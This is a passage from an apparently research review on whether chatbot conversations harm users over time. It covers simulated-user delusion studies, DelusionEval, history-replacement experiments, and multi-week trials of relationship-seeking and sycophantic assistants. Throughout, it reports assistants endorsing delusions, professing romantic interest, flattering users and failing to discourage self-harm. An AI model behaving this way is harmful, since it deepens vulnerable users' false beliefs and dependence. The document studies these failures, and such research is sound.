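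The researchers also estimated slopes for 11 themes, and the steepest was for doubts about whether reality is real. With GPT-5, the theme slopes ranged from 0.006 to 0.013, all well below the overall slope of 0.021. If the themes label individual messages, part of the overall rise may come from conversations moving towards higher-scoring themes, as in the earlier example of a user who turns from discussing paperwork to discussing a death.

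### Comparing users or changing the assistant

The Treatment and Control conversations compare two kinds of simulated user who talk to the same assistants. The comparison can suggest which kind of user's language is more likely to escalate, but it can't isolate the assistant's contribution. A simulated Treatment user has five posts to imitate, many of them probably about unusual experiences. If the conversation opens with a milder post, later messages may rise to the usual level of the posts whatever the assistant writes. Researchers could test this by pairing the simulated user with an assistant that always replies "I see".

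Changing the assistant's instructions is a better test. In another arm of the study, the assistant's prompt included the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and an instruction to respond accordingly. The Treatment slopes became −0.019 with both GPT-5 and Llama-8B and −0.017 with Qwen-8B. The simulated users' instructions stayed the same, so within the simulation the addition to the assistant's prompt changed the slope by about 0.04 per turn. Two people read 100 conversations and judged whether delusion-related language had decreased. Their judgments matched the arm 88% of the time.

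In one example, a user describes an imaginary café that feels destined for them. The ordinary assistant agrees that it sounds more like a memory than a fantasy, while the assistant that sees the score explains that repetition can make an idea feel more certain than it is.

It is less clear why the added line works. The line may help because the assistant can follow the score from message to message, or just because the word "delusion" in the prompt makes the assistant more careful. Adding an arm with random scores and another with a fixed warning would distinguish between these explanations.

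A small pilot suggests that a single instruction may be enough to limit how far an assistant confirms unsupported beliefs. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. Each user talked to three versions of an assistant: one with periodic reminders to stay grounded, one with a safety-minded persona set once, and one with no intervention. Language models then rated how far the assistant confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

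Periodic reminders lowered the rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Their effect differed from that of the one-time instruction by only 0.03 points (interval −0.20 to 0.18). The researchers hid the instructions from the judges, but a separate test identified the policy from the assistant's wording 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The judges may therefore have responded partly to a recognisable style. The ratings also describe what the assistant endorsed, so they don't measure whether the simulated users became more convinced.

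### Writing the user's side in advance

Some studies script the user's messages instead of simulating a user who responds to the model. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 12-turn scenarios in which a delusion develops. All eight tended to perpetuate the delusions more than they challenged them.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on a much larger scale in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They started with 18 reported cases in which chatbots had contributed to severe harm, including suicide, psychosis and anorexia. They used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios by varying age, gender, income and circumstances. The user's messages followed clinical models of how each condition gets worse, and four language models replied. Another model judged that 37% of the classified replies made further harm more likely.

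The user in these scenarios gets worse by design, so their decline isn't evidence of the assistant's influence. The judge also rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation. The study can identify situations in which assistants reply badly, but it can't measure whether replies that look harmless individually add up to harm.

### Does earlier disclosure change the next reply?

Kwok and colleagues designed TraDE (Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation) to test whether an assistant's reply to the same message depends on what the user disclosed earlier. A language model plays a user whose messages follow a fixed sequence of disclosure depths, from level 1 (public facts) to level 4 (emotional vulnerability). In one sequence the user opens up gradually, while in another every message is at level 4. The researchers then add the same test message to both conversations and compare the replies.

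Across four models and 26 measures of behaviour, 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%) differed significantly after correction for multiple testing. Whether the assistant accepted or challenged the user's framing differed most often, significantly so in 18 of 32 comparisons.

The researchers also varied particular features of the history:

| Difference between the two histories | Significant comparisons |
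|---|---|
| Depth and number of deep turns together | 85 of 416 (20.4%) |
| Deepest level reached | 13 of 832 (1.6%) |
| Position of the deepest message | 8 of 375 (2.1%) |
| Order of disclosures | 6 of 832 (0.7%) |
| Average depth, with the deepest level and its position fixed | 10 of 1,248 (0.8%) |

Kwok and colleagues conclude that accumulated exposure to deep disclosure matters more than its peak or order. The last row makes this less certain, because changing average depth alone had almost no detectable effect. The first row may stand out because it involved the largest change in the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of depth, duration and how recent the deep disclosures were.

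They also tested whether effects last. After users had opened up to level 4, 38 combinations of model and behaviour differed from conversations that had stayed shallow. After four more shallow turns, 30 still did, and the median difference was 58% of its original size. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 87% of it would carry over from each turn to the next. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because the researchers followed only differences that were significant at the start.

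In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks during a project. Several turns later, when the user mentioned looking for the marking criteria, the model advised them to stop if the search caused another attack. Some users would find this considerate and others intrusive, but TraDE did not measure people's reactions.

### Continuing real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when they take over partway through a harmful conversation. The researchers selected 677 histories of up to 20 messages, 589 of them unique, from the logs of 18 users who had reported psychological harm. At each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored the reply but never added it to the conversation, so the next user message always followed the original assistant's reply.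 The public release lists 725 histories, so results from it may not match the paper exactly.

The table gives the share of replies with two kinds of behaviour. "Delusional" includes endorsing a user's delusion, and "relationship" includes expressing romantic interest.

| Source of the replies | Delusional | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
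| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet its rate of delusional behaviour was 36 points lower when the researchers ran it again. The researchers had chosen these histories because they contained harmful behaviour, so a second run of the same model would probably show less of it. The original chats may also have included memories or instructions that the test lacked. GPT-4o's second run is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models than the original conversations, and GPT-5.4 still does much better than it.

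Longer histories made the replies worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which the assistant failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of relationship behaviour by about 6. These estimates adjust for how often the earlier assistant replies had shown the same behaviour, so copying alone does not explain the increases.

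Only messages late in long conversations have 350 others before them, so the fairest comparison uses the same messages at every context length. Moore and colleagues also report this comparison. If the judge reads the added messages, its errors could also change with context length.

*DelusionEval* has models continue conversations that another assistant helped to create. It measures how a model behaves once a spiral is under way, which matters to someone who switches to a new model in the middle of a crisis. Neither a good nor a bad result shows whether the model would start a spiral or let one develop in its own conversations.

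### Replacing the assistant's earlier replies

An assistant also reads its own earlier replies, which may influence what it writes next. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding, maths and four other kinds of task. They gave five models each task in pieces over several turns. Then they replayed the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

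Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). The effect varied by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the replacement removed useful earlier code.

The improvement might have come from shortening the conversation, so the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original. Across 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068. Shortening the conversation therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

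They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of these conversations. But they had about six chances per conversation to find an improvement, and a poor result may improve by luck when a model tries again. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they compared replacing a reply with only regenerating the later ones. Replacement raised scores by 0.085 more than regeneration alone (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154), so the original replies seem to have affected the results.

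This study measured task performance, but its method could also be used to study harm. For example, researchers could replace an assistant's flattering replies with neutral ones and see whether its next reply became less flattering. This would help distinguish an assistant that copies its own earlier replies from one that responds mainly to the user.

### The missing half of the loop

History replacement provides evidence about $\phi_X$ in the earlier feedback equations, the effect of the assistant's past replies on its next one. TraDE provides evidence about $\gamma_X$, the effect of the user's messages on the assistant, extended over several turns. In *DelusionEval*, longer histories change both the assistant's past replies and the user's messages at once. None of these studies estimates $\gamma_Y$, the effect of the assistant's reply on the user.

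Cumulative harm depends on how the assistant's answers affect the user. If an assistant endorses a delusion more often after 350 messages, the harm could grow quickly in someone who trusts it and hardly at all in someone writing fiction. The history-replacement study changes every earlier answer to "Acknowledged" but keeps the user's later messages the same, although a real user would probably have complained or left.

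### How far can simulated users be trusted?

With a responsive simulated user, each side of the conversation can influence the other, but the user is a second language model instead of a person. Two models may reinforce each other in ways that people wouldn't, as when copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted into mutual gratitude. In *AI Psychosis*, the slopes were similar with all three assistants, but GPT-5-nano played the user every time. If it tends to go along with whatever its partner suggests, scores could rise with any agreeable assistant. Repeating the study with several models as the user would test this.

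Simulated users may also be stereotypes. A model imitating a person based on five of their posts about paranoia may mention paranoia in every message, while the real person might also ask for a recipe. Scenarios generated from someone's age and income could have the same problem, even if the harm they describe comes from a real case.

Long simulated conversations may also be unrepresentative, because most real chats are far shorter. They are still relevant to severe cases, and researchers could make them more realistic by letting the simulated user leave with a probability estimated from real logs.

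Simulations let researchers avoid assigning vulnerable people to an assistant that they expect to reinforce delusions, which would be unethical. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that developers should look for such risks before releasing a product instead of waiting for someone to be harmed. Researchers can also run the same simulated user with two assistants, repeat each conversation many times and change one instruction at a time. In *AI Psychosis*, the Treatment slopes with Qwen-8B stayed between +0.015 and +0.023 when the researchers changed the conversation length or the amount of randomness in the models' output, but repeating or varying a simulation doesn't correct errors in how the simulated user responds.

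The best evidence on how simulated people change over time comes from a comparison with EMA-style research. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) uses 300 simulated employees, each with a written account of six workdays. It analyses 34 language models that read the accounts and rated four states, including engagement and trust, at the end of each day.

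The models usually reproduced the direction of effects. On average, 84.3% of the links between personality and a person's usual state, and 72.6% of the links between daily circumstances and that day's state, had the same sign as in published research. But the within-person correlations were close to 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in people. Larger models were not consistently more realistic. Six days were too few to estimate the autoregressive effect.

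These simulated employees barely reacted to their circumstances. If simulated chatbot users are equally unresponsive, a study could make a harmful assistant look safe, but if they agree too readily, the study could make a fairly safe assistant look dangerous. We can't tell from the benchmark which is more likely, because its simulated employees never took part in a conversation.

### Checking simulations against people

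Researchers could begin by testing the simulated user one message at a time. They would give it a real conversation up to one of the person's messages, have it write a replacement, and score both versions. This is *DelusionEval* with the roles reversed. If real users become more guarded after a flattering reply while simulated ones become more enthusiastic, the simulation is wrong about how users react to flattery.

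Small errors in a simulated user's messages can accumulate, so researchers would need to compare whole trajectories from simulated and real conversations as well as individual messages. They would need to compare the average slope, how much slopes differ between people, how long changes last and when users leave. The comparison would also have to include people's self-reports, because a simulated user can reproduce someone's wording without reproducing their mood or beliefs. *AI Psychosis* recommends comparing its scores with clinicians' ratings and established clinical scales.

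The most important test is whether a simulation predicts the effect of changing the assistant. Vaid and Whillans caution that simulated people can seem realistic but get the size of a causal effect wrong. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two assistants in a low-risk setting, run the same experiment with simulated users, and record the simulation's prediction before seeing the human results. Suppose the assistants' effects on distress differ by 0.2 points in people and 0.6 in the simulation. Researchers would identify the better assistant from the simulation but overestimate the difference threefold. Repeating the experiment with many pairs of assistants would show whether the error is consistent enough to correct.

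A simulation that passes these tests for everyday stress could still fail for delusions, which would be too dangerous to study in a similar trial. Researchers could instead build simulated users from the early messages in real logs and check whether the simulated users' later messages resemble what the real people wrote. The logs would need to include similar users who were not harmed, because a simulation in which delusions always worsen would match every log from someone who was harmed.

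## What have studies of people over weeks found?

Simulations can't show how people respond to an assistant, so several research teams have followed chatbot users for five days to a year. Most randomly assigned people to different versions of an assistant. The teams relied mainly on questionnaires, which avoid the problems of scoring messages but still have those of self-report.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

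In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People either typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to a more engaging one. Within each group, they discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life.

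The early reports of this trial described several differences between the groups. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, for example, reports that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. The October 2025 version of the paper, however, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

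The way the early analyses handled usage may explain some of the change. The benefit for voice in those analyses appeared after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, but the condition people were assigned could have affected how long they used it. Adjusting for usage therefore risks the same error as comparing only the conversations that reach turn 40, because heavy voice users and heavy text users may be different kinds of people.

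Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the later result doesn't show that chatbots have no effect. The groups may also differ slightly. With about 327 people per mode, and final scores that correlate at 0.7 with starting scores, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, but could easily miss a much smaller one.

People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavier use could have led to worse outcomes, worse outcomes could have led to heavier use, or something else could have caused both. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps account for people who were already lonely, but not for events during the month that affected both use and outcomes.

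Suppose that a fifth of participants go through a break-up after the first survey. The break-up adds 0.5 points to their final loneliness and five minutes to their daily use, while chatting has no effect on loneliness. If nothing else affects usage, a regression will show 0.1 points more loneliness for each extra minute of daily use, however well it is adjusted for the starting score. To estimate the effect of usage, researchers would need to assign it, for instance by asking a random half of participants to chat for five minutes a day and the others for thirty.

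### Heavy users outside the trial

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, carried out a companion analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. They ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness and dependence, without anyone reading the conversations. They also compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with randomly chosen users of the same mode.

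Power users' conversations generally contained more emotional cues than the other group's, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues. But the two groups gave broadly similar answers in a survey with 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups.

The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. People entered the power-user group on an unusually busy day, so their use would tend to fall afterwards even if their relationship with ChatGPT stayed the same. Selecting people on an unusually quiet day would make them seem to become more attached, so the entry rule affects any trajectory that starts on the day of entry.

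Long conversations can also appear to contain more emotional cues than they do. When Phang and colleagues classified individual messages, they counted a cue as present in a conversation if any message triggered the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, about 10% of 10-message conversations would contain a false alarm, compared with about 63% of 100-message ones. They acknowledge this bias and report an adjusted analysis. For the power-user comparison, they classified each conversation as a whole, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

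Both papers link heavy use with signs of dependence. That agreement makes the association more believable but adds little evidence about cause, because people in both studies chose how much to chat.

### Making an assistant more like a friend

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how strongly an assistant tried to form a relationship. They found a direction in Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity that, when added, made its replies warmer and more personal. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they made five versions, ranging from a cold, formal assistant (−1) to one that joked, professed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own (+1).

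In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and drop-out did not differ significantly between groups.

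The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the study or measured at its end.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Feeling understood by the assistant (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
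| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects over four weeks. Relationship-seeking changed how people felt about the assistant much more than it changed their general wellbeing.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth of +0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. A straight line fitted to the five doses would not have shown this peak. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 has a warmth of about +0.28.

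Kirk and colleagues describe a growing gap between "liking" the assistant and "wanting" it. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness about the conversations ending rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones.

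That rise came mainly in the last week. In earlier weeks, people knew they would talk to the assistant again on Monday, but in the fourth week they were about to lose access to it. Their answers may therefore reflect a reaction to losing access more than an attachment that grew steadily over the month, and a slope fitted to four weekly averages can't distinguish between the two.

The researchers also sorted people into four profiles by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. In one profile, 23% of people came to want the assistant more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. But if profiles depended only on the direction of each trajectory, random variation would put about 25% of people in each profile even if nobody's feelings had changed. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. It suggests one additional person with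 this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This estimate is also tentative, because the relationship-seeking versions started with higher ratings and so had further to fall.

Conversation topic had a small effect on wellbeing. After four weeks, people who had discussed emotional topics scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than those who had discussed policy (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11 lower). To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people from a separate study who had a single conversation and returned about a month later. The emotional-topics group was no worse off than these people, while the policy group was better off.

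Emotional conversations may therefore have displaced something more beneficial without doing direct harm. This interpretation has weaker support than the trial's other findings, because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. The estimate for policy conversations is also uncertain. The paper reports an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the figures is probably a misprint.

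The trial provides some of the clearest evidence of a change in belief. By the end, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were 4.9 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI systems are actually conscious, although most still thought they were not. In the single-conversation study, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Repeated exposure may have caused the larger shift, but comparing the two studies can't establish that.

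It is also hard to say which part of the relationship-seeking style changed people's beliefs. An assistant that talks about its own feelings gives users a fairly direct reason to think it has some. In tests of the model, turning up the same direction also made it more sycophantic, so warmth and agreement varied together.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three GPT-4o assistants to isolate the effect of agreement. The assistants had the same instructions on tone and style, but one agreed with the user, one stayed neutral, and one questioned the user's reasoning. Because GPT-4o tends to agree anyway, the researchers used a second pass to remove any leftover approval from the neutral assistant's replies.

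The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of the assistants or to a group with no assigned assistant. People with an assistant had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. They chose from topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. An assistant's agreement is more likely to matter in such conversations, so the results may overstate its effects in ordinary use.

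People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral assistant, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI was also 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (0.19 standard deviations). The groups did not differ significantly in time spent with other people, intellectual humility or how understood they felt by others.

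The difference in social satisfaction could mean that the sycophantic assistant made people less satisfied, or that the neutral one made them more satisfied by helping them think through problems. Satisfaction was measured weekly, but people without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys, so there is no weekly record of their satisfaction to settle the question.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the shift towards AI advice appeared early and persisted, which is evidence of a lasting difference but doesn't look like accumulation. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the assistant over the three weeks, and this feeling rose more steeply in the sycophantic group, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. The analysis had no random slopes, so the difference in steepness is probably less certain than it looks.

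The researchers propose that social satisfaction was lower because the assistant made people feel almost as understood as their friends did. The narrower gap between feeling understood by AI and by people statistically accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomise how understood people felt, and someone unhappy with their friends might give lower ratings both for satisfaction and for feeling understood by them. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that sycophancy lowers satisfaction by making people blame others, at least after short exposure.

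Attrition was 15.7% among people with an assistant and 10% among those without. The paper reports no significant difference between conditions, but the test statistic and p-value match a comparison of three groups, presumably the three assistants. If the four groups were about the same size, the difference between people with and without an assistant would be significant. Higher attrition among people with an assistant isn't surprising, since 12 conversations are much more work than two surveys. This difference matters little for comparing the assistants with one another, but it could bias a comparison with people who had none.

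### When every group changes

In the five-day personalisation trial by Akbulut and colleagues, described earlier, closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.6 points in every group between the first session and the fifth. Without the groups whose chatbot had no memory, this rise could have been mistaken for an effect of being remembered.

To learn whether the conversations themselves increased closeness, researchers would need another comparison group. People without a chatbot would have nothing to feel close to, so this group could use one for an impersonal task, such as planning meals. If closeness also rose by 0.4 points among the meal planners, only 0.2 of the 0.6 points would come from discussing relationships.

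Attitudes changed in every group too. After five days, people were more accepting of others seeking friendship from chatbots (up 0.47 points) or sharing intimate information with them (up 0.74). These changes could have come from the conversations or from answering a long series of questions about chatbots. They are larger than most differences between the groups, but the trial provides weaker evidence about what caused them.

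In the first session, before the chatbot with memory had anything to remember, its users were 0.34 points less willing to take its advice than the comparison group, who used the ordinary chatbot. The researchers suggest that the difference came from extra instructions they had given the personalised chatbots. Because the groups' chatbots differed in instructions as well as memory, later differences between the groups could also partly reflect those instructions.

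Of the 1,107 people who started, 999 completed all five sessions, and drop-out was similar across groups. The analysis includes only people who completed every session, so anyone who left because they found the chatbot unpleasant is missing from the average trajectory. This may make growing closeness look more widespread than it was.

Other studies have used comparison groups suited to broader outcomes. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which students texted a chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The journal group controls for the effect of a daily routine, and the group texting a fellow student shows whether a chatbot adds anything to ordinary contact. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compared users of a wellbeing app with a control group after two, four and six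 weeks. Its model tests whether the groups' scores change differently over time, so a change shared by both groups doesn't count as an effect of the app.

Standardised effect sizes from these trials can be misleading when compared directly, because the same number can come from different calculations. Akbulut and colleagues report an effect of 0.19 for the rise in closeness, and Ibrahim and colleagues report 0.19 for preferring AI advice. The closeness figure is a change of 0.15 points per session, divided by the variation left over within people. The advice figure is a 0.37-point difference between groups, divided by the variation between people's averages.

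### A week with a role-play companion

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to traditional EMA. The researchers built a platform modelled on Character.ai, where users talk to fictional characters, and recruited 102 people in Australia who already used AI companions of this kind. Participants chatted on days 1 to 7 and stopped for days 8 to 14. While chatting, they chose an emoji three times a day to report their mood. They also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, on days 0, 7 and 14.

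Deng and colleagues divided participants into a healthy group and three vulnerable groups, based on their depression, loneliness and social anxiety at the start. The healthy group stayed fairly stable. The vulnerable groups felt some relief while using the companion, but their emotions fluctuated more, and in some cases their depression scores worsened after they stopped. They conclude that short-term relief can hide longer-term deterioration.

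The timing of the mood reports makes the relief hard to interpret. A prompt appeared after every five minutes of interaction, so participants didn't report their mood just before a chat or later in the evening. Someone might feel better at minute 15 than at minute 5 but worse than before they opened the app. The second week had no chats and therefore no mood reports. The evidence of later deterioration comes from a different questionnaire, which participants completed once.

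The standard PHQ-8 asks about the past two weeks. If participants followed that instruction, their day 7 answers covered the week before the study and the week with the companion, and their day 14 answers covered the week with the companion and the week without it. Because both sets of answers include the week with the companion, a change between them would not cleanly compare that week with the week without it.

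The data are also unusually complete. The paper includes 2,142 mood reports, which is exactly three a day from 102 people for seven days. Either nobody missed a prompt, or the 102 are only the people who answered every one, which would exclude anyone who felt too bad to continue.

Even if depression did worsen after day 7, several explanations remain possible without a group of non-users or a group that kept chatting. The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce on day 14 if researchers had randomly assigned people to keep using the companion, stop after a week or never start.

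| Explanation | People who kept using it | People who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes harm that relief hides | Worse than non-users | Worse than non-users |
| Use helps, but only while it lasts | Better than non-users | Same as non-users |
| Losing the companion is upsetting | Same as non-users | Worse than non-users |
| Something else made everyone worse | Same as non-users | Same as non-users |

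Only the first row supports the idea of masked deterioration. In the second, the companion is beneficial, and the apparent harm in the study is the end of that benefit. The third would be a real harm from companions, but the remedy would be to help people stop gradually. The existing data include only people who stopped, so they aren't enough to distinguish between these rows.

Deng and colleagues also found that risky content appeared less predictably in vulnerable users' conversations. The study had 102 people in four groups, so a few unusual users could make a whole group look unpredictable. This makes the result a weak basis for predicting who will come to harm, though it is a good reason to study vulnerable users separately in a larger trial.

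### One year later

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, contacted people a year after they had taken part in a five-week experiment. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) describes that experiment, in which 89 people used an assigned chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day and 60 others used AI as they normally would. Attachment rose in the first group, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence.

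The follow-up reached 114 of the 149 people. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI a year earlier, including escape, company, entertainment and getting things done, now reported more problematic use. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or work through difficulties was the most important factor, even for people whose original motives were practical. Of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, including loneliness and mental-health status, only age was reliably related to problematic use.

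Suh and colleagues measured motives in 2024 and problematic use only in 2025, so the later answers can't have influenced the earlier ones. But some people may already have had trouble controlling their use in 2024, which could have shaped their motives then. The study can therefore show that motives predict who reports problems a year later, but not that anyone's use became more problematic during that year.

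The link between emotional use and problematic use is also hard to interpret. The follow-up survey asked about people's purposes and their problematic use at the same time, and its problematic-use scale was adapted from one that includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Someone who uses AI to manage feelings will score higher on such an item almost by definition. Researchers could check how much this matters by removing the overlapping items and repeating the analysis.

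The larger year-long panel, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, measured chatbot use and loneliness over time, but its results depended on which loneliness questionnaire the researchers used. The longest studies so far provide the weakest evidence about cause, because neither year-long panel randomised what people did.

### Do the differences grow?

A difference between randomised groups at the end of a study may have appeared on the first day and stayed the same. To show accumulation, a study must find that the difference grew over time. The table shows how some of the differences changed. The final closeness figure is calculated from the reported slope.

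| Randomised comparison | Outcome | Difference at the start | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or avoiding, four weeks | Engaging (0–100) | 11 | 4 |
| Emotional or policy topics, four weeks | Reliance on the assistant (0–100) | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Emotional or policy topics, four weeks | Comfort sharing personal thoughts (0–100) | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| Memory or no personalisation, five days | Closeness (points) | −0.05 | 0.07 |

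The middle two rows are the best evidence here that effects accumulate. Participants discussed randomly assigned topics, and both gaps widened significantly between the first week and the fourth. However, the measure of reliance includes acting on the assistant's advice, and a debate about UK policy offers little advice to act on. The reliance gap may have widened partly because people with emotional topics had more chances to act on advice. It is also unclear whether feeling more comfortable sharing personal thoughts is a harm, a benefit or neither.

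The trials found opposite trends in how understood people felt. In the sycophancy trial, that feeling rose over three weeks. In Kirk's trial, it fell by 1.7 points per week on a 100-point scale, and a little faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk's measure also included feeling connected to the assistant, participants rated it weekly instead of after every conversation, and the model was smaller. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, so neither trend can be generalized yet.

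The trials are more consistent on wellbeing. Fang's trial detected no effect of its assigned conditions, and Kirk's detected no effect of relationship-seeking. Ibrahim's found that the sycophantic assistant did not affect emotional wellbeing differently from the other two. Emotional topics had a small disadvantage in Kirk's trial, but this doesn't contradict Fang's result, because Fang's trial could not reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

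Short-term improvements in mood also don't seem to last. People felt better right after sessions in MEM-STRESS, after Heffner's five-minute conversations, and after talking to Kirk's relationship-seeking versions. But after a month, the people who had used Kirk's relationship-seeking versions had no better emotional health than those who had used the colder ones.

These trials barely test the link between heavy use and poor wellbeing, so they don't contradict it. They varied the assistant's style or the topic while asking everyone with an assistant to chat for a similar amount of time. Even if a chatbot's style had no effect on loneliness, an extra hour of use each day could have a large one. The five-week experiment that compared assigned daily use with ordinary use comes closer to testing the link, but with 149 people it could detect only fairly large effects.

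None of these studies is large enough to rule out rare, severe harm of the kind found in the logs of people who reported delusional spirals. If none of 2,000 participants in a trial developed a delusion, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 1,500 in every million users. Some studies also exclude the people most likely to be affected. Deng and colleagues, for instance, excluded anyone with a serious mental-health condition. This was the responsible choice, but it means that their results don't apply to those users.

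## When does a measured change count as harm?

A trial can show that an assistant raised people's distress scores by 0.2 points without showing that it harmed anyone. Some changes are too small to notice, and some large ones are welcome, since people often ask for advice in order to change. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that researchers must therefore specify which outcome would be adverse and let others challenge that choice as well as the evidence.

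A score can change by more than measurement error would explain, and a person can move into a different state, for example from coping to depressed. Harm to a person's life, such as lost sleep, lost friends or self-injury, can occur with or without either of these changes.

### Reliable and noticeable change

Clinicians often use the reliable change index to judge whether one person's score has changed by more than measurement error. *Developing an Emotion- and Memory-Processing Group Intervention for PTSD with complex features* gives the usual formula for the smallest reliable change:

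$$1.96 \times SD \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

$SD$ is the standard deviation of people's initial scores, and $r$ is the questionnaire's reliability, from 0 to 1. For example, the PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. With a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.85, its smallest reliable change would be 5.4 points. The UK's NHS talking-therapy programme requires 6 points, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*.

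Clinically significant change instead means crossing from the range typical of healthy people to the range typical of patients, or back. This criterion ignores measurement error, as *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service Delivery* points out. With a common PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, the two criteria can disagree:

| Score before | Score after | Reliable change? | Crosses the cut-off? |
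|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
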